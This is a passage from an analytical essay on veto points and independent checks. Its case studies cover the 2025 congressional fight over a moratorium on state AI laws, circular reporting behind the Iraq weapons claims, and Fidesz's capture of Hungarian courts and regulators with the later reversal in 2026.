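Finally, members in these models know exactly how the sponsor produces its evidence. They know that the test passes three-sevenths of bad projects, and this knowledge limits the sponsor to 60%. If they believe that figure but the test passes everything, they will approve every project, good or bad. Requiring unanimity would not prevent this, and neither would giving each member a separate test if all five tests are rigged and the members trust them.

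## Two chambers of Congress and the proposed ban on state AI laws

The models of bribery and persuasion assume that committee members know what they are voting on. On 22 May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a huge budget bill by one vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, and a member who voted for the bill later said she hadn't known about it. On 1 July, the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

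### The clause and its backers

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the proposed ban on 11 May (Tech Policy Press, 2025). It was part of a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million for AI and new computer systems (GovExec, *Reconciliation text includes $500 million for modernization and AI at Commerce*, 2025). The ban would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce (AGORA, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201*, 2025). Any statistical process could count as an automated decision system if its score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision. The ban would therefore have covered state rules on AI in hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation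 would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

States could still have enforced criminal penalties. They could also have enforced a law that met three conditions: its main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, it put no special requirements on AI, and any fees it charged were reasonable. The text joined these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading, a general consumer-protection law that treated AI like any other product could have failed because its main purpose was not to make AI easier to deploy.

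Supporters gave public reasons for the ban. State legislatures considered 635 AI bills in 2024 and enacted nearly 100, and another 1,000 bills followed in 2025, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that favoured the clause. Companies that sell the same software everywhere could face conflicting rules. PBS reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Senator Ted Cruz of Texas it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulation. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the House committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, told colleagues that state laws could "jeopardize our technological leadership".

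Google and OpenAI both wanted Congress to take over AI regulation from the states, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The industry had lobbied for light, uniform rules, but the proposed ban still surprised people who follow the industry closely, as The Financial Express' *House Republicans include a 10-year ban on US states regulating AI* noted. This was ordinary lobbying, since legislators could agree with the companies on the merits and nobody gained lasting control over what Congress decides. The episode shows how two chambers handled a proposal that a wealthy industry liked and many other people opposed.

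Opponents of the ban lobbied too. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, according to Inside Privacy. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, argued that states were acting where Congress had not, citing the lack of a federal privacy law. Parents whose children had died after online harms also asked senators to remove the clause.

### How the clause passed the House

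Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. A budget bill that uses a procedure called reconciliation needs only a simple majority, so the clause's backers could avoid the 60-vote requirement by putting the clause in such a bill. The bill mainly covered taxes, energy and border security.

At 11:50 p.m. on 21 May, the House took up the terms for considering the bill, including a waiver of all points of order against considering it, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). Members then voted 215 to 214 for the whole package, with one voting "present", according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025). All 215 votes in favour came from Republicans. The vote took place on 22 May, as IAPP reported, although the Cloakroom lists it under the legislative day of 21 May.

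Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes. In early June she wrote that she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there", the Washington Examiner reported. At a hearing on 5 June, she said she had thought she "was voting on taxes, energy, and border security", according to MeriTalk. Mike Flood of Nebraska told constituents he would have opposed a different provision, which limited judges' power to punish people for defying court orders, had he known about it, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office republished.

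If Greene had voted no and nothing else had changed, the bill would have failed 214 to 215, though party leaders who needed her vote would probably have offered to drop or soften the clause. Either way, one more member who read the bill carefully could have stopped the ban in the House. The text had been public for 11 days, and the committee had considered it on 13 May, so a determined member had time to find the clause. Politicians may also find it convenient to plead ignorance after an unpopular vote, and we can't tell from two admissions how many other Republicans knew.

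Still, a member who doesn't read a clause is no check on it, because she approves it whenever she approves the bill. The 215 votes were therefore not 215 separate judgements about state AI laws. They had a common cause, since the same tax cuts gave every Republican a reason to vote for the whole package.

### What the Senate added

Opponents had another forty days to fight the moratorium while the bill was in the Senate. Soon after the House vote, Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had called the moratorium "terrible policy" and promised to do all he could to remove it. Greene's complaint came in the same period.

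The Senate's budget rules didn't keep the ban out of the reconciliation bill, although some lawyers had expected them to. The Byrd rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget from such bills, and LawAI, a legal research group, thought the ban clearly broke it. The rules may have encouraged the Senate to replace the flat ban with a condition on grants, under which states that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, the official who interprets the rules, cleared this version on 21 June. On 27 June she ruled that a narrower one could also stay, according to News From The States.

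On 29 June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban, agreed on a compromise. Under its text (Congressional Record, 2025), the pause would have lasted five years and exempted general laws on matters such as children's online safety and the use of a person's likeness, provided they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A state that took the new money and then enforced a forbidden law could lose grant funds, and the wording did not limit that penalty to the new money. Some Republicans were already worried that popular internet grants were at risk (Axios, 2025).

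Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. Cruz told the Senate that it "would have passed easily" and that President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He withdrew it and suggested that the Senate remove the whole section by voice vote. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the section. The vote took place on 1 July, as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) confirms, although the Record prints it under 30 June, when the sitting began.

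The 99 votes make the defeat look more certain than it was. Cruz voted to remove the section he had championed because the deal had already collapsed. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the compromise, four Republicans could have defeated it. Cruz had reason to exaggerate how much support he had, and Hawley was an early opponent. But with the president in favour, a five-year moratorium may have come within a few votes of passing.

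The Senate's most useful contribution was a separate vote on the moratorium. Senators could offer amendments one after another in a marathon session, so a member who liked the tax cuts could reject the moratorium without losing them, which representatives could not do. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. If the Senate had also voted only on the whole package, it might well have approved the moratorium, while a single chamber that allowed a vote on each disputed clause might have removed it in May.

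Different constituencies also mattered, mainly through state officials. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on emerging technology while the states were protecting children and entertainers, and she mentioned the concerns of governors, state legislators and attorneys general. None of these officials could veto the bill, but they had their own powers to defend and did not owe their jobs to congressional leaders. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led the Republican governors' letter. Madison hoped that officeholders' ambitions would check one another, and the state officials' opposition is close to that, although an official who defends a state's power may be defending a bad law.

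The case also shows a limit to counting veto players by party. Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, which under Tsebelis's absorption rule might have counted as little more than one veto player. They acted almost as one on taxes but disagreed on state AI laws.

### The same aim by other routes

The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed the bill the next day without the moratorium. By November, Republicans were again circulating language to override state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That effort produced no law either.

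Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging states' AI laws, and states whose AI laws counted as "onerous" would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme. The grant condition resembled the one the Senate had just removed, but it needed no vote in Congress.

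In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, an argument EPIC had already made about the president.

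Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before a court had resolved the lawsuits over it from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which is based on giving people notice, on 14 May 2026. EPIC said it removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but the legislature had amended the act before, so the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused it.

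| Date | Route | Whose approval it needed | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Clause in the budget bill | Both chambers and the president | Senate removed it |
| November 2025 | New language in Congress | Both chambers and the president | No statute |
| December 2025 | Executive order | The president | Task force and grant condition, but no repeal of state laws |
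| 2026 | Lawsuits over Colorado's act | A court | State rewrote the act before a ruling |
| July 2026 | Trade commission statement | The commission | Proposal |
| June 2026 onwards | Obernolte–Trahan bills | Both chambers and the president | No statute |

The veto points in Congress stopped a national ban on state AI laws for at least 17 months and pushed the policy towards routes that needed fewer approvals. Those routes have less force. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and a later president can revoke the order. But a lawsuit or the loss of a grant can make a state reconsider its law without a vote in Congress, so a measure of capture based only on statutes would miss part of the pressure on states.

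Proposals in Congress became narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft published in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It paired federal rules for advanced AI with a three-year override of some state laws. Their later FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan called for the federal rules to set a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. By then, opponents who had blocked the 2025 ban could bargain over its replacement.

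### Blocking federal rules

The same obstacles can protect an industry that wants no federal rules. A regulatory bill ordinarily needs a House majority, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, but an opponent only has to stop it at one stage. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September 2026, after AI companies themselves had issued stark warnings, Congress still had no safety bill with enough support. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would lose America its lead over China. Trump called the threat a "hoax". The Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote.

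A few leaders who control the schedule can therefore keep the rules as they are, whatever most members want. If a company had gained lasting control over even one of those leaders, the result would be capture by inaction, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. The evidence from 2026 fits ordinary disagreement at least as well as it fits capture. Johnson gave a public reason that many voters share, and some of the resistance to the Obernolte–Trahan bill came from AI-safety advocates and Democrats who disliked its limits on state laws.

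Studies of American policymaking find a similar tilt towards existing policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with public opinion and the positions of interest groups. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to federalism, the separation of powers and the two-chamber Congress. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were working. Policy had not changed after four years on roughly six in ten of them, and the side with more money was not much more likely to win. The book suggests that existing policy already reflects the advantages that wealthy interests won earlier.

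Neither study isolates the effect of a second chamber or a supermajority rule. Comparing American states doesn't help much, because only Nebraska has a single-chamber legislature. The research gives good evidence that American institutions favour existing policy, but much weaker evidence that an extra chamber reduces lobbyists' influence overall. Where existing policy suits an industry, an extra chamber may increase the influence of that industry's lobbyists.

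Elections can change who holds the veto points without removing them. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

State legislatures give supporters of regulation other places to pass a law when Congress doesn't act. Suppose an industry can block an AI bill in any one legislature, including Congress, 83% of the time, the figure for a blocker facing five independent approvers at p = 0.3. If ten states also tried to pass bills and their decisions were independent, the industry would block all ten only 16% of the time. The moratorium would have spared the industry those ten contests and left only the one in Congress, where it was strongest. Having many states helps less than this calculation suggests, because the same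 lobbyists can take the same arguments to every state capitol.

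## One false source and many institutions: the Iraq weapons claims of 2002 and 2003

Separate institutions can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same information. In October 2002, both chambers of Congress authorised war against Iraq, days after American intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The agencies based the biological weapons claim almost entirely on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had never managed to question.

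The CIA later suspected that Curveball had lied to get permanent asylum, and it found no evidence that anyone had directed him, so this was not a case of capture. But his story got past a long series of people who should have checked it.

### From Germany to the Security Council

Curveball, whom the National Security Archive identifies as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, was a chemical engineer who had left Iraq for Germany. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, German intelligence handled him and sent his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found in its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq that the agency circulated almost 100 of his reports on mobile biological weapons factories between January 2000 and September 2001.

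Each organisation left the checking to another. Defence officials told the commission that they were only a "conduit" for the reports and that analysts should judge their credibility. CIA analysts found Curveball's story detailed and technically plausible, but this could not show whether he had seen what he described. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, saying he refused to speak to them.

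Analysts and officials had reasons to doubt Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the vehicles used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool them. In April 2002, a second allied service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it continued to back his reports officially. That autumn, a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up, and that the service would deny having said so. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other sources. He relied on checks that nobody had made, as did the committee members who voted yes because they trusted one another's tests.

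In December 2000, American intelligence agencies wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq was producing biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In October 2002, they issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the claim about mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources".

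The intelligence agencies had prepared the estimate in about three weeks, with one all-day meeting to settle differences and no outside reviewers. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) quotes a senior official who thought outside experts would only have added "an amen chorus". He may have been right, since nearly every expert started from the same belief about Iraq.

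On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council. He and his staff had spent days removing doubtful claims from the speech, but the WMD Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told him about the doubts over Curveball. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, and the deputy director. Tenet denied it, and the deputy said he did not remember such a warning.

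The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and soon withdrew his reports. He had said he was at a fatal accident in a mobile factory in 1998, but travel records showed he was not in Iraq at the time.

### How one source can look like several

Circular reporting occurs when one source's claim returns through several channels and looks like confirmation. Allied intelligence services often exchange reports without naming their informants, so two services can cite each other's reports without knowing that both reports come from the same person. The commission thought extensive sharing of this kind helped explain why Western services seemed unanimous about Iraq. Even within the CIA, analysts often couldn't tell whether a series of reports came from one informant or several.

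Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the factories exist, and an informant is three times as likely to report them if they exist as if they don't. One report should raise the analyst's confidence to 75%, and four independent reports should raise it to almost 99%. But if all four come from the same informant, the last three add no evidence. An analyst who mistakes them for independent reports will put the risk of error at about 1% when it is 25%.

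Three other informants, who supplied one report each, also appeared to support Curveball. One of them later retracted his story. Another had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. In May 2002, the defence agency warned that the exile group's informant was a fabricator but did not withdraw his original report. Analysts began using the report again in July, and it contributed to both the estimate and Powell's speech.

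Documents can mislead in the same way. An allied service gave the CIA three reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger, one of which included the supposed text of the agreement. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that seemed to document the deal. The papers were forgeries, and the CIA eventually concluded that the earlier reports came from the same forgeries.

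Curveball's reports on biological weapons also influenced the assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons, which he had said nothing about. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they thought a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Readers of the estimate saw two alarming conclusions without knowing that the one about chemical weapons partly depended on the one about biological weapons.

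Officers also produced agreement by dismissing people who disagreed. Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, and officers tended to treat such statements as disinformation. If 16 of 20 informants deny that weapons exist and an agency believes only the other four, its files will show four sources that agree. That agreement would mean very little, even if the four had never met.

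### What each approver knew

President George W. Bush sought consent from Congress and support from allied governments and the Security Council. The House authorised force by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October 2002 (Voteview, *Key Vote 107th Congress > House > Vote 961*), and the Senate did so the next day by 77 to 23 (Voteview, *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 617*). Britain's House of Commons backed the war by 412 to 149 in March 2003. A Security Council resolution needed nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

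| Body | Evidence of its own | Evidence from the shared pool | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | Almost none | The October estimate and official briefings | Approved |
| Senate | Almost none, though its intelligence committee could question the agencies | The same estimate and briefings | Approved |
| British government | Its own informants, some of whom proved unreliable | Reports from allied services | Joined the invasion |
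| German government | Direct access to Curveball | Reports from allied services | Opposed the war |
| Security Council | UN inspectors' visits from November 2002 | Powell's speech and members' own intelligence | Did not adopt a second resolution |

The House and Senate were separate bodies in Madison's sense, with different constituencies and terms of office. But their judgments of Iraq's weapons were hardly independent, because neither had its own informants or satellites and both depended on the same estimate. They would have the same problem if both took advice from a single AI system.

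Few members read the estimate closely. Congressional aides who guarded the document recalled that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives read beyond its five-page summary, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop (2004). In a later survey, The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read all 92 pages. Senators had an obvious reason to remember reading the full estimate, and no surviving record shows which count is right.

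Readers of the estimate reached different conclusions. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, voted against the war and cited the dissents in the estimate, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. Pat Roberts, a Republican on the same committee, told The Hill that the estimate had convinced him Iraq possessed banned weapons. Three of the four senators who had written to ask for an estimate, or for help in getting one, voted against the war, but they may have asked because they already had doubts.

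Reading the whole estimate would have helped senators catch some errors but not others. They would have found disagreements about Iraq's nuclear programme and drones. But officials told the Senate Intelligence Committee that no agency had significantly dissented on biological weapons, and the estimate described Curveball as an Iraqi defector whom the agencies considered "credible". A senator could not have learned from that description that the CIA had never questioned him.

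The public had even less information. In the classified text, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile, then estimated its size. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported the committee's criticism that officials had systematically altered such passages in the unclassified version.

Britain shows that having separate informants is not enough. The Butler Review's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), an official British inquiry, found serious flaws in the reports on Iraqi production of biological agents. Britain also had a separate chain of informants who reported that Iraq was making such weapons. According to the Acronym Institute, that chain had collapsed by July 2003 because the person at the end of it denied having supplied the information. Britain was therefore misled by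 a different source in the same direction as Curveball.

That probably wasn't a coincidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than they had thought, and Iraq then spent years obstructing inspectors. American and British analysts both expected to find hidden weapons, which made them more willing to believe anyone who reported some. A shared expectation like this can lead several services to accept different false stories.

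### Where independence held

American agencies disagreed most sharply about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had more expertise in nuclear technology, thought the tubes were not for centrifuges, and the State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Investigators concluded after the war that Iraq had wanted the tubes for rockets.

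The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other purchases and on the supposed uranium deal with Niger, which no other agency used to support that conclusion. The CIA would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes. The two agencies were counted as agreeing in the estimate, though neither relied on the other's main reason. An Energy analyst told the WMD Commission that the department had faced no political pressure, but also that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding. The department used its separate expertise to assess the tubes, but it seems to have been reluctant to disagree with the other agencies on the main question.

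Most agencies thought that Iraq probably intended its small drones to spread biological agents, but the Air Force thought other missions were more likely. The Senate committee later judged that the Air Force's view fitted the evidence better.

Unlike these agencies, UN inspectors had access to the sites. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously demanded that Iraq cooperate with inspections, and the inspectors returned that month. They visited a vaccine institute that the agencies suspected of making biological agents and found no sign of such work. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspected nuclear sites, found that the evidence in Iraq fully supported the explanation that the tubes were for rockets.

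The same agency exposed the Niger forgeries. State Department analysts had doubted the papers in October 2002, but the CIA went months without examining them properly. The inspectors needed no secret source to see at once that the papers were fakes. They contained forged signatures and misspelled words, and one referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday. The agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council about the forgeries on 7 March 2003 (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*).

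Separate evidence protected only those who were willing to believe it. The CIA responded to the inspectors' findings on the tubes by suggesting that Iraq had deceived them. When inspectors found no biological weapons at suspected sites, many analysts dismissed the finding because they thought the inspectors were inexperienced and Iraq was good at hiding things.

### Why the Security Council did not agree

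In early 2003, the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution to clear the way for war. They dropped it on 17 March without a vote, because France had said it would veto the text and the sponsors had not secured nine votes.

Germany's position shows how much interests could matter. The German government knew more about Curveball than any other and had passed his reports to its allies. But Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had already ruled out joining a war in the summer of 2002, during his election campaign. The inspectors returned months later, so their findings can't explain his original decision, and there is no sign that private doubts about Curveball explain it either. German voters opposed the war, which gave Schröder a strong reason to resist it regardless of what weapons Iraq had.

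France and Russia had commercial ties with Iraq and did not want the United States to decide such matters alone. France's government also argued that inspections were working and should continue, and its case grew stronger with each site where inspectors found nothing.

There is a stronger case that separate evidence mattered to the six undecided members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. They had good reasons to please the United States, and they lacked intelligence services that could test its claims about Iraq. The inspectors gave them an account that did not come from Washington. But the public in several of these countries strongly opposed the war, so we can't credit the inspectors alone for their governments' reluctance. Both probably mattered, because governments with a reason at home to question the American case could base their doubts on the inspectors' reports.

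The United States and Britain invaded on 20 March despite the Council's refusal, arguing that earlier resolutions already permitted force. As with the executive order on state AI laws, the sponsors found a way around the veto.

### Politics, fear and false evidence

Many people doubt that false intelligence caused the votes in Congress. Curveball's claims concerned biological weapons. The nuclear claims rested mainly on the tubes, and the chemical claims mainly on satellite images of trucks. Powell gave his speech almost four months after Congress voted. The *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution of 2002*, which the Congressional Record prints in full, also cited Iraq's earlier aggression, its repression of its own people and its breaches of UN resolutions.

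Members of Congress had strong political reasons to vote yes. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had happened only 13 months earlier, and congressional elections were less than four weeks away. In September 2002, one senator had complained in the Congressional Record that the administration wanted a decision on war within weeks. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, told the House that the White House had already written the resolution. He said that members could influence only the size of the majority (Sherman 2002, *Further Consideration For H. RES. 114, Authorization For Use Of Military Force*).

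Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who voted no, argued in *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* that the administration had repeatedly made its case by ignoring or contradicting the intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* reports that on the eve of Powell's speech, a CIA official wrote to a worried colleague that the people in charge probably weren't very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about.

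The votes help to separate the effects of shared information from those of shared incentives. Both parties had access to the same estimate, but 98% of Republican senators voted yes, compared with 58% of Democrats, according to party figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Some in Congress Rethinking War Vote Based on False Data*. In the House, the shares were about 97% and 39%. Since the estimate alone would not have divided the parties this way, loyalty to a Republican president, or greater trust in him, must explain much of the gap. Most members also showed little interest in more information. The House voted 325 to 101 against a motion to require the president to report on the war's effects on national security before using force, according to ProPublica's *H.J.RES.114*.

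The intelligence could still have mattered despite those figures. Fear of another attack was itself a shared influence on members' votes, but they feared Iraq partly because officials had told them it had weapons that could kill thousands. Defeating the resolution outright would have required 82 representatives or 28 senators to switch sides, though eighteen senators would have been enough to sustain a filibuster. Removing Curveball's reports alone seems unlikely to have changed that many votes. If the agencies had admitted in their estimate how little they knew about all three weapons programmes, eighteen senators might have switched.

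Incentives may also have shaped the information. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that the sudden hardening of the agencies' assessments in 2002 suggested, but did not prove, that policymakers had influenced them. The WMD Commission questioned the analysts closely and found that none had changed a judgement under political pressure. But it found that many expected war and felt that challenges to the accepted view would be unwelcome. Analysts in that position may accept weaker evidence when it fits the accepted view, without noticing that they are doing so.

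In the common-cause formula, c can stand for a false report or a shared fear, but the two need different remedies. After the war, the National Intelligence Council began requiring agencies to review the reliability of their sources before using them in an estimate. Such a review could have exposed how heavily the agencies relied on Curveball, and might have stopped them from using another informant they had already identified as a fabricator. It would not have changed the election date or made a frightened public more patient. Holding the vote later might have reduced the political pressure, and by December 2002 members of Congress could also have begun to hear what the inspectors were finding.

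## Courts and agencies under one appointing power: Hungary, South Korea and the United States

A government that chooses who sits on a court or commission doesn't have to persuade or deceive its members. After 2010, Hungary kept its constitutional court, election commission, media regulator and chief prosecutor, but one party gained the power to fill all of them. South Korea's president tried to use force instead in December 2024 and failed within about six hours. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that presidents may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission for any reason. The ruling probably applies to dozens of similar agencies.

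### How 53% of the vote became two-thirds of the seats

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 52.7% of the national list vote. A proportional share would have been 204 of the 386 seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. They won 263, five more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution.

The extra seats came mainly from the 176 single-member districts, where Fidesz faced a divided opposition and won 173. It also won 87 of the 146 regional list seats. The remaining 64 seats were meant to compensate parties whose district candidates had lost. Fidesz got only three of these, but 64 seats were too few to offset its district wins.

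Two-thirds of this single chamber could change the constitution without a referendum or anyone else's consent. An earlier parliament had tried to make the constitution harder to replace by requiring four-fifths of members to agree on the rules for drafting a new one. But two-thirds of members could repeal that requirement, and they did so in 2010, as Miklós Bánkuti, Gábor Halmai and Kim Lane Scheppele explain in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (2012).

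### Filling the courts and regulators

Fidesz began with nominations to the Constitutional Court. Until 2010, each party in parliament had one member on the nominating committee, so a candidate needed support from several parties before the two-thirds vote that elected judges. Fidesz changed the committee's membership to reflect each party's share of seats in parliament. Fidesz could then nominate and elect judges alone.

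That autumn, the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on large severance payments to public employees. Parliament responded by removing the court's power to review budget and tax laws, except for violations of a few listed rights.

In 2011, Hungary's parliament enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15. The governing party could fill the four new seats immediately, so it needed only four of the older seats for a majority of eight, instead of the six it had needed before. If the 11 older seats had become vacant at an even rate over nine-year terms, the wait for a majority would have fallen from almost five years to just over three.

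Hungary's new constitution took effect in January 2012. It let parliament choose the president of the Constitutional Court, whom the judges had previously chosen, and stopped ordinary citizens from challenging laws that did not affect them. The court still annulled several important laws in 2012 and early 2013. In March 2013, parliament wrote some of the annulled provisions into the constitution and barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. By then, Fidesz alone had chosen most of the judges.

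Parliament also cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, forcing out more than 200 of them, many in senior posts. The Constitutional Court annulled the change in July 2012, and the European Union's top court ruled against it that November. But new judges already held many of the senior posts, so some of the judges who returned did not get their old jobs back. The head of a new judicial office, whom parliament had elected to a nine-year term, had wide power over appointments.

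András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, had publicly criticised these reforms. Parliament ended his six-year term early by reorganising the court and requiring its president to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, which excluded Baka's 17 years at the European Court of Human Rights.

Fidesz took control of regulators in a similar way. Parliament elected all five members of a new Media Council to nine-year terms, all from Fidesz's candidates. It also ended the terms of the election commission's non-party members and chose their replacements. A new election law followed, and in 2014 Fidesz won about 45% of the list vote and 133 of 199 seats, exactly the number needed for a two-thirds majority. Fidesz governed with such a majority for 14 years in all, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026).

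Hungary had almost as many formal institutional checks in 2013 as in 2009, but by 2013 a party with two-thirds of the seats in the country's single-chamber parliament could choose the members of each. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, such bodies count as a single veto player once their members agree with the government.

### The 2026 election and what it reversed

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz on 12 April 2026 and won a two-thirds majority of its own. With a smaller majority, it could have done much less. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, explains that the constitution required a two-thirds vote for laws in about 35 areas, including parts of tax and family policy. A Budget Council with Fidesz appointees could also veto the budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not adopted one by the end of March.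 A government with 55% of the seats might therefore have lost office because Fidesz's appointees had blocked its budget.

Magyar had promised before the election to dismiss Orbán's appointees, including the president, the chief prosecutor and the head of the supreme court, according to ICTJ's *Hungary's Parliament Votes to Remove Orban-Appointed President from Office* (2026). In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past service, which prevents Orbán from returning to the post. On 13 July, it passed the 17th amendment to the constitution by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). One sentence of the amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz majority had elected in 2024.

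| Rule | Under Fidesz | After the 17th amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the Constitutional Court's president | Parliament | The court's judges |
| Term of a Constitutional Court judge | 12 years | 9 years, without re-election |
| Age limit for those judges | None | 70, which ended four judges' terms |
| Court's review of budget and tax laws | Restricted | Restored |
| Term of the head of the supreme court | 9 years | 6 years, with judges more involved in nominations |
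| Budget Council | Could veto the budget | No veto |
| Laws needing two-thirds | About 35 areas | Fewer, with tax and public finance among those removed |

Sulyok had asked the Constitutional Court in June to interpret the constitution before parliament could act. Seven of its 15 judges withdrew, leaving fewer than the ten required, so the court cancelled the hearing, Daily News Hungary reported. Sulyok then signed the amendment that removed him, according to Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026). Magyar said that "the final obstacle to our joint decisions taking effect" had gone, while Orbán called the result tyranny, DW reported. The chief prosecutor, Gábor Bálint Nagy, whom the previous parliament had elected in 2025, resigned after Magyar repeatedly called on him to go, according to Insight Hungary's *Sulyok signs law ending his term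 in office* (2026). Magyar also paused public broadcasting, which Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, described as part of dismantling Orbán's system with Orbán's own methods.

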